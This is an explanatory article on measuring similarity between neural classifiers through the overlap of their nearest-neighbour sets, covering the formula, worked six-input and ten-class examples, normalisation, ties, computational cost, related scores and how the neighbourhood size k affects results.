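# Comparing neural classifiers by the overlap of their nearest-neighbour sets

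## What it means to compare two classifiers on the same inputs

A neural classifier is a neural network that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Researchers often want to know how alike two classifiers are. For example, someone building an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined by vote, wants members that fail on different inputs, and someone who has trained a small network to imitate a large one wants to know how well the imitation worked. One way to compare two models is to run both on the same set of inputs, called the evaluation set, and list for each input the k others in the set that each model places nearest to it. The neighbour overlap of the two models is the fraction of neighbours that their lists share, averaged over all the inputs. Much of the literature calls this mutual k-nearest-neighbour alignment, or mutual k-NN.

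Finding nearest neighbours requires each model to turn inputs into numbers with a measurable distance between them. A classifier produces such numbers at several stages as it computes its answer.

### From image to label

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used a typical set-up of 224 by 224 pixel images and networks trained to distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A colour image of that size enters the network as about 150,000 numbers, three for each pixel. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list. The list an internal layer produces for an input is a vector of activations, and these are the input's features at that layer. Its length depends on the architecture. The last internal layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, produces 2,048 numbers per image, while that of the smaller ResNet-18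 produces 512.

From these last features the final layer computes one number per class. The numbers are the logits, the classifier's raw class scores, and they can be of any size and either sign. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit for class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and car, and an image gets the logits 2, 1 and −1. Softmax gives 70.5% for cat, 26% for dog and 3.5% for car. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, which here is "cat". If the dog logit were 1.9, the probabilities for cat and dog would be about 51% and 46%, but the label would still be "cat". The label therefore doesn't show how close the decision was. Softmax also loses information, because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

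### Equal accuracy, different errors

The usual way to judge a classifier is its accuracy, the share of inputs that it labels correctly. As a way to compare two classifiers it is poor. Take three models and five images:

| Image | True label | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | dog | cat | dog |
| 2 | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| 3 | car | car | car | car |
| 4 | cat | cat | cat | cat |
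| 5 | car | car | dog | car |

All three classifiers have an accuracy of 80%. A and C give the same label every time, mistakes included, while A and B agree on only three of the five images. Geirhos and colleagues designed a score called error consistency to capture this difference. It measures whether two classifiers fail on the same inputs more often than expected by chance. The score is 1 for A and C and −0.25 for A and B. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that the score can reach its full range only when the two classifiers have equal accuracy.

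*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm et al., 2025) reports this effect in sets of 50 medical image classifiers. Within a set, the models differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. Across all the sets, only two models differed significantly in accuracy from the best model in their set. Yet the share of images on which the models in a set did not all agree ranged from 1.2%, for one architecture on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasounds. These figures include images on which only one of the 50 models gave a different label, so two models picked at random would disagree less often. Still, the diagnosis for some patients depended on the random seed, and comparing accuracies would not reveal this.

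### Functional and representational similarity

In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) sort the alternatives to accuracy by the part of the network they examine. Functional similarity is the similarity of two models' outputs on the same inputs, whether those outputs are labels, probabilities or logits. Representational similarity is the similarity of their internal features on those inputs. In general, neither implies the other, so a single measurement is not enough.

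Two models can have the same outputs and different features, much as two sorting algorithms return the same sorted list by different routes, a comparison that Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, draw. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out the mathematics for the simplest network with an inside. It has two layers and no nonlinearity: the first turns an input $x$ into features $h = W_1 x$, and the second turns the features into the output $W_2 h$. Now take any invertible matrix $Q$, replace $W_1$ by $QW_1$, and replace $W_2$ by $W_2Q^{-1}$. The features become $Qh$, but the output is

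$$W_2 Q^{-1} Q W_1 x = W_2 W_1 x,$$

exactly as before. Since $Q$ may stretch some directions and squash others, inputs that used to sit close together can end up far apart. Braun and colleagues went as far as choosing weights for which the features of the items in a small learning task trace the outline of an elephant, while the network still solves the task. The converse takes less work: keep $W_1$, change $W_2$, and the same features lead to different outputs.

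The implication also fails for nonlinear networks, which include real classifiers. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, study nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. Adding a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero changes such a network's features but not its output. A neuron can also be split into copies that together contribute what the original did. With very small networks that compute XOR (output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1), they show pairs that compute exactly the same function although their similarities between inputs are nearly uncorrelated, and pairs that compute different functions although those similarities are highly correlated.

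These are existence proofs, and they don't show to what extent ordinary training produces such solutions. Both works give some reason to think that it may produce only some of them. Among the linear networks of Braun and colleagues that solve a task, those with the smallest weights all have the same similarities between inputs, and requiring a network to tolerate noise in its weights also removes most of its freedom. Theiss and colleagues find that a preference for small weights also determines the similarities in nonlinear networks. Two separately trained classifiers may therefore resemble each other internally more than the algebra requires, but whether they do has to be measured.

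Klabunde and colleagues note that if two models' outputs differ substantially, their features must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference. They also caution that two models may agree on an evaluation set merely because its inputs are easy, and still disagree on unusual inputs.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, but not the reverse. The proof depends on a demanding definition, under which two sets of features are similar if they serve equally well for reconstructing the whole input. Features that are similar in this sense also serve equally well for every task whose answer the input determines. This result is compatible with that of Braun and colleagues because it concerns what one could read out of the features, while their networks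 can have the same features and still differ in what their final layers do with them.

### Why features need an indirect comparison

Logits are easy to compare directly because the third logit, for example, stands for the same class in both models. Features don't correspond in this way. The two models may have feature vectors of different lengths, such as 512 and 2,048, which can't be subtracted from each other. Even when the lengths match, the order of the neurons is arbitrary, because swapping two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change what the network computes. Rotating the features also leaves the output unchanged if the next layer undoes the rotation.

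Suppose a model represents each photograph with two numbers, placing two cats at (4, 1) and (4, 2) and a car at (0, 5). A second model has the same features rotated by a quarter turn, so the cats are at (−1, 4) and (−2, 4) and the car is at (−5, 0). The distances between photographs are the same in both models, although the features look unrelated when compared number by number. The cats are 1 apart, and the car is about 5.7 from the first cat and 5 from the second.

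*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposes measuring how similar every pair of inputs is within each model, then comparing the two resulting tables. With n inputs, each table has n rows and n columns, whatever the width of the layer, and its entries stay the same if the layer's units are reordered or its activation space is rotated. The paper's score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), uses every entry in both tables, while neighbour overlap uses only the few largest entries in each row.

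Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity score should not ignore every invertible linear change of the features, including stretching, even though the next layer can undo any such change. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, a linear map can generally carry any set of feature vectors onto any other, so every pair of models would count as identical under a score that ignored all such maps. Stretching the features also affects training, and networks that start from different random weights tend to develop similar distances between inputs, which suggests that the distances carry information. However, a score based on distances will register some differences that have no effect on the output, like the stretching by $Q$ above.

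### Distance and nearest neighbours

Two measures of closeness are in common use, and they apply to features and logits alike. The Euclidean distance between vectors $u$ and $v$ is the ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i - v_i)^2}$. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

where $\lVert u\rVert$ is the length of $u$. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, however long they are.

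The choice between Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can change which input counts as nearest. Suppose an image has logits (2, 1) for cat and dog, and we compare it with two others, at (6, 3) and (1, 2). By Euclidean distance, the image at (1, 2) is nearer, at 1.4 against 4.5, although the model classifies it as "dog". By cosine similarity, the image at (6, 3) is nearer, at 1 against 0.8, because its logits are in the same ratio as the first image's and differ only in that the model is more confident. If all the vectors have the same length, the two measures give the same ranking.

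Reordering and rotation leave both measures unchanged. Multiplying all of a model's vectors by one positive constant doesn't change the nearest neighbours either, because it preserves angles and multiplies every Euclidean distance by the same factor. Adding a constant vector to all of them preserves Euclidean distances but changes angles. Klabunde and colleagues treat cosine similarity as the default for neighbour-based scores.

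An input's nearest neighbour, for a given model and layer, is the other input in the evaluation set with the smallest distance to it, or the highest similarity. The k closest inputs form its neighbour set. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) compares these sets using the internal features of three vision models: CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions; DINOv2, which learned from images without labels; and ViT-21K, an image classifier. The neighbours came from ImageNet's training images. For a picture of an envelope and one of a hornbill, all three models retrieve similar neighbours. For a flying bird and a black swan, the neighbours diverge, and linear classifiers on top of the three sets of features also give conflicting labels. Across 10,000 images, all three classifiers were right on 68.3% of those where the models shared at least 40% of their 50 nearest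 neighbours, and on 24.1% of those where they shared less than 10%. This is an association, and hard images could well cause both the divergent neighbours and the errors.

### Three meanings of "alignment"

The usual name of the score contains the word "alignment", which has other meanings in neighbouring fields. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues use "representational alignment" to mean that the similarities between inputs are alike in two models, and they measure it with mutual k-NN. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) calls a model "human-aligned" if its internal representations match those of people who see the same things. In the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), the word means that an AI system behaves in line with human intentions and values, as it does in most discussions of AI safety.

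Agreement between models is weak evidence of agreement with people. Geirhos and colleagues found that image classifiers made very consistent errors with one another, but on two of their sets of altered images the consistency between classifiers and people was close to zero. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) found that models matched people about as often as they matched each other. It tested 17 classifiers hardened against deliberately misleading inputs, using images synthesised to provoke disagreement. Two people gave matching answers 81.3% of the time, a model and a person 67.3%, and two models 67.2%. Both experiments compared outputs, not features. A better classifier is also not necessarily closer to human judgement. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite work in which the stronger object-recognition models often matched human judgements less well.

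Neighbour overlap is alignment in the sense of Huh and colleagues. It compares two models on a set of inputs without using human judgements or aims, so two classifiers can score high while both group images in ways no person would.

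## How the neighbour-overlap score is computed

Computing neighbour overlap takes two trained models, n inputs and a value for k, but no labels and no further training. Whoever runs the comparison picks one layer in each model, either an internal layer or the logits, and then follows six steps:

1. Run both models on the n inputs and store the vector that each model produces for each input. The inputs keep the same numbers in both models, so input 7 is the same photograph throughout.
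2. Normalise the vectors, usually by dividing each one by its length.
3. Within each model, measure the distance from every input to every other input, and list the numbers of the k nearest. An input doesn't count as its own neighbour.
4. For each input, count the numbers that occur in both models' lists.
5. Divide each count by k.
6. Average the results over all n inputs.

If $N_A(i)$ is the set of the k inputs that model A places nearest to input $i$, and $N_B(i)$ is the same for model B, the score is

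$$O_k(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k},$$

where the vertical bars stand for the number of elements in a set. The score lies between 0 and 1, and swapping the models doesn't change it. Every distance in the calculation is between two vectors of the same model, and only the input numbers pass from one model to the other, so the two layers may differ in width.

Some papers write the same score differently. *To Align or Not to Align* (2025) counts the pairs $(i, j)$ in which $j$ is a neighbour of $i$ in both models, then divides by $\sqrt{c_A c_B}$, where $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the counts from comparing each model with itself. Each of the $n$ inputs contributes all $k$ of its neighbours to these counts, so $c_A = c_B = nk$ and the score equals $O_k$.

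### An example with six inputs

Suppose two models sort six inputs, a to f, into class 0 or class 1, and choose class 1 when its probability is above one half. The distance between two inputs is the absolute difference between their class-1 probabilities. Including the class-0 probabilities would multiply every distance by √2 without changing the rankings. The example skips the normalisation in step 2.

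| Input | A's probability | B's probability | A's neighbours, nearest first | B's neighbours, nearest first | Shared, k=1 | k=2 | k=3 | k=4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | .05 | .10 | b c d e f | c b e f d | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| b | .10 | .25 | a c d e f | c a e f d | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| c | .20 | .15 | b a d e f | a b e f d | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| d | .70 | .90 | e f c b a | f e b c a | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
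| e | .85 | .60 | f d c b a | f d b c a | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| f | .95 | .80 | e d c b a | d e b c a | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In model A, input b is 0.05 away from input a and c is 0.15 away, so b is closer. In model B, c is closer. With k = 1, the models' neighbour sets for a are therefore {b} and {c}, which have no members in common. Of the six inputs, only e has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap is 1/6.

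With k = 2, the overlap is 1, because both models put a, b and c in one group and d, e and f in another, and each input's two nearest neighbours are the rest of its group. With k = 3, every set also includes one input from the other group. For a, b and c, model A adds d and model B adds e. For d, e and f, model A adds c and model B adds b. The two models' sets then share two of three neighbours for every input, so the overlap is 2/3. With k = 4, the sets share three of four neighbours for a, b and c and all four for d, e and f, so the overlap is (3 × 3/4 + 3 × 1)/6 = 7/8. With k = 5, every set contains all the other inputs, so any two models would score 1.

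The two models give the same label to all six inputs, so their agreement rate is 1, while the overlap ranges from 1/6 to 1 depending on k.

Step 3 leaves out the input itself because it is at distance 0 from itself in every model and would take up one of the k places in both lists. If it were included, any two models would score 1 with k = 1. With k = 2, each set would hold the input and its nearest neighbour, and the score in this example would be (1 + 1/6)/2 = 7/12.

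### Normalisation

Step 2 matters most when a program ranks neighbours by the dot product $\sum_i u_i v_i$, which grows with the length of the vectors. Suppose an input lies at (1, 0), a similar one at (1, 0.1), and an outlier at (50, 200). The first input's dot product is 1 with the similar input and 50 with the outlier, so the program ranks the outlier as nearer. Dividing each vector by its length turns the dot product into the cosine similarity, which is 0.995 for the similar input and 0.24 for the outlier.

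Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, measured the damage such outliers can do. In separate tests on 1,000 synthetic points and 10,000 feature vectors from an image classifier, they moved 2% of the vectors by increasing amounts and compared the altered set with the original. The neighbour overlap eventually fell almost to zero, although the other 98% of the vectors were unchanged. They traced the drop to the dot product, which lets a single very long vector enter the neighbour sets of a great many others.

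Huh and colleagues divided each feature vector by its length before comparing image and language models. They also cut off feature values above the 95th percentile, because transformers, the architecture of most language models, tend to produce a few extreme values.

Inputs that appear in very many neighbour sets, known as hubs, also occur with ordinary Euclidean distance, so dividing by length does not guarantee that there will be none. In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) ran the classifier ResNet-152 on 90,000 ImageNet images with k set to 30. An image belongs to 30 neighbour sets on average, but at one intermediate layer a single image belonged to 75,663. Most hubs were very simple pictures, such as dots or blobs on a nearly uniform background.

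### Ties

Klabunde and colleagues define the neighbour set so that every member is strictly nearer than every non-member. If two inputs tie for the last place, no such set exists, and the score is then not well defined, as Soares and colleagues point out. In the six-input example, if model A gave c a probability of .15 instead of .20, a and c would both be .05 away from b. With k = 1, the overlap would then be 1/6 if the program picked a as the neighbour of b, and 1/3 if it picked c.

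Ties are rare among feature vectors with hundreds of decimal values. They are more common among outputs because a very confident classifier can give many inputs a probability that the computer rounds to exactly 1. If the only output is a label, all inputs with the same label tie.

A program therefore needs a rule for breaking ties. Always taking the lowest-numbered input is risky because it can inflate the overlap. If two models each give the same output for all inputs, all distances are 0, both models' lists contain the lowest-numbered inputs, and the overlap is 1, although neither model distinguishes between any inputs. Breaking ties at random, separately in each model, avoids this. The two models would then score k/(n−1) on average, which is the overlap expected by chance. Repeating the random choice and averaging the scores removes most of the remaining noise.

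### Cost

Step 3 takes nearly all the computation. With n inputs there are n(n−1)/2 pairs per model, and the computation for each pair grows with the length of the vectors. There are about half a million distances for 1,000 inputs, and about 1.25 billion for the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. A full table of distances for those images would fill 10 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. However, a program can work through the table a few rows at a time and keep only the neighbour lists, which take up about 2 megabytes for k = 10, so time is a tighter limit than memory.

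Huh and colleagues used about 1,000 inputs, while Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) used up to millions in *Back into Plato's Cave*. Computing every distance between a million inputs requires about 500 billion pairwise comparisons per model.

A common shortcut is to split the inputs into small batches, compute the score within each batch and average the results. Soares and colleagues warn that this gives a biased estimate. An input's ten nearest neighbours in a batch of 1,000 are generally not its ten nearest in the whole set, so the batched score measures something different. When they compared the features of an image classifier before and after training, batches of 100 gave errors between 0.01 and 0.1 for the standard batched scores. Batches of 1,000 gave smaller errors, but the error of neighbour overlap stayed high however many batches they averaged.

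Because the score is an average over inputs, a random sample of inputs can estimate it without this bias, provided that the search for each one's neighbours covers the entire evaluation set. For 1,000 sampled images out of 50,000, this requires computing 50 million distances per model instead of 1.25 billion.

### Where the formula comes from

Collell and Moens (2018), in *Do Neural Network Cross-Modal Mappings Really Bridge Modalities?*, introduced the formula as "mean nearest neighbor overlap". They were studying systems that translate between images and text. Such a system trains a network to turn, for example, an image's feature vector into the vector of the matching word, and then looks up the words nearest to the prediction. This works only if the predicted vectors have the right neighbours, which the usual training loss, the mean squared distance between prediction and target, doesn't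 measure directly.

Collell and Moens computed the neighbour overlap of the predicted vectors with both the target vectors and the input vectors, using k = 10 on test data from three datasets. In every combination of dataset, direction of translation, image features and type of mapping, the predictions shared more neighbours with the inputs than with the targets. For linear maps from ResNet image features to word vectors, the overlap was 0.68 with the images and 0.26 with the words. The mapped vectors were in the word space but largely kept the neighbourhoods of the images. Collell and Moens suggest that this happens because networks are continuous functions, which tend to map nearby points to nearby points, and because an image doesn't contain enough information to predict a text vector exactly.

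Doimo and colleagues applied the same formula, as "neighborhood overlap", to different layers of one classifier. They wrote it with tables of zeros and ones. The entry $A^l_{ij}$ is 1 if input $j$ is among the k nearest to input $i$ at layer $l$, and the overlap between layers $l$ and $m$ is

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} A^l_{ij}\,A^m_{ij}}{nk}.$$

The product is 1 only where both entries are 1, so the sum counts the shared neighbours of all inputs. In ResNet-152, the overlap between an internal layer and the output layer stayed close to zero up to layer 142. It reached 0.35 at layer 151 and 0.73 at layer 152, the last before the output. About a quarter of the neighbours therefore differ between the last features and the outputs computed from them. The overlap between two classifiers is likely to depend on whether it is measured on their last features or their logits, so a reported score means little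 unless the layer is specified.

The notation of Doimo and colleagues also makes it easy to compare a model with the true labels. Replacing one of the tables with a table whose entry is 1 if two inputs belong to the same class gives the average fraction of an input's neighbours that share its class, an older quantity called the neighbouring hit.

Huh and colleagues named the score mutual k-NN, and most later papers use that name. They computed it on internal features, with k = 10. They compared image models with each other on 1,000 photographs. To compare image models with language models, they used 1,024 captioned pictures, giving the picture to the image model and the caption to the language model. The two models can receive different inputs because the formula needs only a shared numbering, in which each picture has the same number as its caption.

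Collell and Moens believed their measure was the first of its kind. Whether it was depends on how much variation one allows, since Huh and colleagues describe their own measure as a variant of several others, including one that Oron and colleagues published in 2017. The count of shared neighbours is also used in dimensionality reduction, which compresses long vectors into short ones, often to plot them. The checkatlas documentation page *co-KNN AUC & co-KNN size* uses the average number of neighbours shared before and after compression to grade how well the compression preserves local structure. Dividing this average by k gives the overlap score.

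### Two meanings of "mutual"

In "mutual k-NN", "mutual" means that both models have the neighbour in their lists. "Mutual nearest neighbours" usually means two points that are each other's nearest neighbours. In model A of the example, with k = 1, a and b are mutual nearest neighbours in this usual sense. The points b and c are not, because the nearest neighbour of c is b, but the nearest neighbour of b is a. The neighbour overlap for c depends only on whether model B also places b nearest to c, not on whether c is the nearest neighbour of b.

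The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a vector $x_i$ from one set and a vector $y_j$ from another as mutual nearest neighbours if each is among the k vectors in its own set nearest to the other. This requires a common space in which to measure distances between the two models' vectors. The survey lists the score of Huh and colleagues as a variant, but that score compares two lists of neighbours for a point whose match is already known, rather than finding matches across the two sets. Soares and colleagues use the name "Mutual Nearest Neighbors" for neighbour overlap itself.

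### Jaccard similarity

Klabunde and colleagues describe a version that divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of inputs in either set, instead of by k. This ratio of intersection to union is called the Jaccard similarity. If two sets of k neighbours share m, their union has 2k − m members. With o = m/k for the overlap at that input, the Jaccard similarity is

$$\frac{m}{2k-m} = \frac{o}{2-o}.$$

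Jaccard similarity equals the overlap at 0 and 1 and is lower in between. An overlap of 0.2 corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of 0.11, so mistaking one for the other nearly halves or doubles a low score. The mistake is easy to make because Huh and colleagues describe mutual k-NN as "intersection over union" in a table of scores, but their formula divides the size of the intersection by k.

The conversion holds for individual inputs but not for averages. In the six-input example with k = 1, each input has an overlap of 0 or 1. The two scores are equal at those values, so the average Jaccard similarity is 1/6, the same as the average overlap. Converting the average overlap would instead give 1/11.

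Overlap and Jaccard similarity can rank pairs of models differently. Suppose k is 10, and one pair of models shares six neighbours for every input, while another pair shares all ten for half of the inputs and none for the rest. The first pair has a higher average overlap (0.6 against 0.5) but a lower average Jaccard similarity (0.43 against 0.5), because Jaccard similarity gives extra weight to inputs where the sets match completely.

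### Versions that use order or distance

Neighbour overlap ignores the order of the k nearest neighbours. In the example with k = 2, the overlap is 1 even though the two classifiers rank the two neighbours in opposite order for five of the six inputs. Several other scores depend on this order.

Rank similarity, which Klabunde and colleagues take from work by Wang and colleagues, looks at the position of each shared neighbour in the two lists. If neighbour $j$ has rank $r_A$ in model A and $r_B$ in model B, it contributes

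$$\frac{2}{(1+|r_A-r_B|)(r_A+r_B)}.$$

The factor $1+|r_A-r_B|$ penalises a difference in rank, and $r_A+r_B$ reduces the weight of distant neighbours. Dividing the sum by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$, where m is the number of shared neighbours, makes the maximum 1. In the example with k = 2, input e scores 1 and the other inputs score 4/9, for an average of 0.54.

Rank similarity depends only on the neighbours that both lists share, so two lists of ten that have the same nearest neighbour and no others in common still score 1. Wang and colleagues therefore multiply it by the Jaccard similarity, which lowers the score in this example to 1/19.

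Huh and colleagues also list two scores that depend on the order of the neighbours. Edit k-NN counts the changes needed to turn one list into the other. LCS k-NN finds the longest series of neighbours that occur in the same order in both lists, and divides its length by k. In the example with k = 2, LCS k-NN is 1 for input e and 1/2 for each of the others, with an average of 0.58.

Soares and colleagues' Triplet Similarity Index is the fraction of cases in which both models agree on which of two inputs is nearer to a third, so it needs no cut-off at k. The example has 60 such comparisons, ten for each input, and the models agree on 46 of them, which gives a score of 0.77. Unrelated models would score about 0.5. If there are no ties, the index is 1 exactly when the neighbour overlap is 1 for every k from 1 to n − 2.

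Order still says nothing about how far away the neighbours are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds this by giving each shared neighbour a weight,

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde D_A(i,j) - \log \tilde D_B(i,j)|}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $\tilde D_A(i,j)$ is the distance between the two inputs in model A, divided by the 90th percentile of all distances in that model so that the scales match. The parameter τ sets the strictness. With τ = 1, a shared neighbour that is twice as far away in one model as in the other counts as half a neighbour. As τ grows, all weights approach 1 and the score approaches ordinary overlap. CKNNA also accounts for the strength of similarities, by restricting CKA to near neighbours.

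### Cycle k-NN

Cycle k-NN, another score in the list of Huh and colleagues, counts an input as passing if at least one of its k neighbours in model B has that input among its own k neighbours in model A. The score is the fraction of inputs that pass.

The cycle score can be higher than the neighbour overlap, although *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) calls it stricter. In the six-input example with k = 1, input b passes because its neighbour in B is c, and c's neighbour in A is b. Input e passes in the same way through f, and no other input passes, so the cycle score is 1/3, twice the overlap. With k = 3, every input passes and the cycle score is 1, while the overlap is 2/3. An input needs only one successful trip to pass, and a larger k allows more trips.

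The cycle score can also be lower than the overlap. Model A compared with itself has an overlap of 1 at any k, but its cycle score at k = 1 is 2/3. The nearest neighbour of input c is b, whose nearest neighbour is a, and the nearest neighbour of d is e, whose nearest neighbour is f, so neither c nor d is reached again. A cycle score below 1 therefore doesn't imply that two models differ. When k is greater than 1, the number of inputs that pass may also depend on which model is used first.

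### What leaves the score unchanged

Gröger and colleagues note that neighbour overlap stays the same under any change that preserves the neighbour sets. Such changes include rotation, reordering, uniform scaling and any distortion of the distances that keeps their order, such as squaring them all.

The overlap can also stay at 1 after much larger changes. Soares and colleagues construct two well-separated clusters of k vectors each and compare k − 1 neighbours, so each vector's neighbour set is the rest of its cluster. Shuffling the positions within one cluster changes which members are close to each other, but the overlap with the original remains 1. In another construction, with three clusters, moving one cluster from near the second to near the third also leaves the overlap at 1.

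Because of the same property, a score computed from outputs does not depend on which class is which. If each of model B's probabilities p in the six-input example were replaced by 1 − p, all gaps between inputs would stay the same, and so would the overlap with model A at every k, but the two models would now disagree on all six labels.

However, a change that looks harmless, such as replacing probabilities with differences between logits, can alter the neighbour sets. With two classes, softmax turns the difference between the logits into a probability, and a larger difference always gives a larger probability. The inputs therefore have the same order on both scales, but different spacing. In model A, the probabilities of d, e and f are .70, .85 and .95, so e is nearer to f. The corresponding logit differences, ln(p/(1−p)), are 0.85, 1.73 and 2.94, so e is nearer to d. No nearest neighbour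 changes in model B. With k = 1, the overlap of the two models is 1/6 on probabilities and 0 on logit differences.

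## How the neighbourhood size changes what is measured

In the six-input example, the overlap between the same two models ranged from 1/6 to 1 depending on k. The choice of k matters just as much in larger evaluation sets, where its effect also depends on the number of inputs, n. The ten images nearest to a photograph among a thousand resemble it less than the ten nearest among a million, so k = 10 is a different test in each set.

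### Ten classes, perfectly separated

Suppose two classifiers run on 1,000 images, 100 in each of 10 classes. Both separate the classes perfectly, so each image is nearer to the 99 others in its class than to any image from another class. For each image, each model ranks those 99 in random order, followed by the 900 images from other classes in random order, independently of the other model.

For k up to 99, each neighbour set is a random selection of k of the 99 classmates. An image in model A's set is also in model B's with probability k/99, so the expected overlap is

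$$O_k = \frac{k}{99}, \qquad k \le 99.$$

For larger k, both sets contain all 99 classmates plus a random selection of k − 99 of the 900 other images. Two such selections share $(k-99)^2/900$ images on average, so

$$O_k = \frac{99 + (k-99)^2/900}{k}, \qquad k \ge 99.$$

| k | Expected overlap | Chance overlap, k/999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.10 |
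| 200 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 314 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| 500 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 999 | 1 | 1 |

The models seem to have little in common if the score is computed only at k = 10, and to agree completely if it is computed only at k = 99. Below the class size, the score depends on how the models order images within a class, which they do differently. At k = 99 it depends only on the division into classes, which is the same in both. At larger k, images from other classes enter the sets and the overlap drops to a minimum of 0.48 near k = 314. It then climbs back to 1 because the sets include nearly all the images.

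The overlap of 0.10 at k = 10 is ten times the chance overlap, but it comes entirely from the shared classes, which narrow the random selection from 999 images to 99. Two models that perfectly separate classes of c images and order them at random within each class have an expected overlap of k/(c−1) for k below c. This is a useful baseline for labelled evaluation sets. With k = 30 and 300 images per class, as in the experiment of Doimo and colleagues, it is about 0.10. They found a much higher overlap of 0.73 between the last features and the outputs of ResNet-152, so the final layer must also keep much of the order within classes.

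Real classifiers probably also agree to some extent on which classes are similar. Suppose that in both models, the images nearest to each cat are the 99 other cats, followed by the 100 dogs. The overlap for a cat would then dip to 0.83 at k = 149 and return to 1 at k = 199, where both sets hold all of these images. A curve of the overlap against k can therefore peak at the size of each grouping the two models share.

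Now suppose we add more images of the same ten classes, and the two models still order them at random within each class. With 1,000 images per class, the overlap at k = 10 falls to 10/999, or 0.01, and with 100,000 per class it falls to 0.0001, even though the models agree on exactly as much as before. If k grows in proportion to the set, to 100 and then to 10,000, the overlap stays at 0.10.

### Why a single k is ambiguous

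Researchers in dimensionality reduction, who use the overlap to compare vectors before and after compression, faced the same problem earlier. *How to Evaluate Dimensionality Reduction?* (Lueks, Mokbel and colleagues, 2011) describes the practice of computing the overlap for every k from 1 to n − 1 and plotting the curve. It also describes dividing the curve into a local and a global part at the k where the overlap exceeds chance by the largest margin. In the ten-class example, the largest margin is 0.90, at k = 99, so the method recovers the class size without labels.

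*Spectral Overlap and a Comparison of Parameter-Free, Dimensionality Reduction Quality Metrics* (2019) reports a curve with an early peak, a decline and a second rise at large k for 1,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes. The ten-class calculation gives the same shape. However, the "swiss roll", a rolled-up sheet of points without classes, also gives this shape, so a peak alone does not prove that class structure caused it.

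Lueks and colleagues object that k controls both which neighbours matter and which changes count as errors. The overlap falls when a neighbour moves from rank k to rank k + 1, but not when one moves from rank 1 to rank k. They illustrate this with a row of points in which adjacent points swap places. No rank changes by more than four, but the overlap is below 1 at k = 5 and at every larger k short of the full set, because some neighbour always crosses the limit. They propose separate parameters for the range of ranks that matter and the size of the rank error to tolerate.

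### Rules for choosing k

The most common neighbourhood size is k = 10. Huh and colleagues used it with about 1,000 inputs, and found that the trend they were looking for was clearer at small k in a related score, CKNNA. Later work has used the same k on sets of other sizes. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (2026), which compares features of the same astronomical objects in two sky surveys, uses k = 10 with 3,277 objects. Ten neighbours are about 1% of the set in the first case and 0.3% in the second.

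Doimo and colleagues set k to one tenth of the number of images per class. This keeps each neighbour set much smaller than a class, but it requires labels. They found that the overlap changed from layer to layer in much the same way over a wide range of k. The sharp transition near the output became hard to see only at k = 300. Each image shares its class with 299 others, so a set of 300 neighbours cannot fit inside one class.

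Koepke and colleagues use k = n/100 alongside fixed values, which keeps the proportion that Huh and colleagues had, whatever the size of the set. How k compares with the size of a class then depends only on the number of classes, if they are equal in size. With ten classes, n/100 is a tenth of a class. With 100 it is a whole class, and with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet it is ten classes. On ImageNet, a score at k = n/100 therefore depends mainly on which classes the models place near each other, and hardly on the order within a class.

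| Evaluation set | n | Images per class | Fixed k | One tenth of a class | n/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-class example | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 test set (small photographs, ten classes) | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet validation set | 50,000 | 50 | 10 | 5 | 500 |
| ImageNet images of Doimo and colleagues | 90,000 | 300 | 10 | 30 | 900 |

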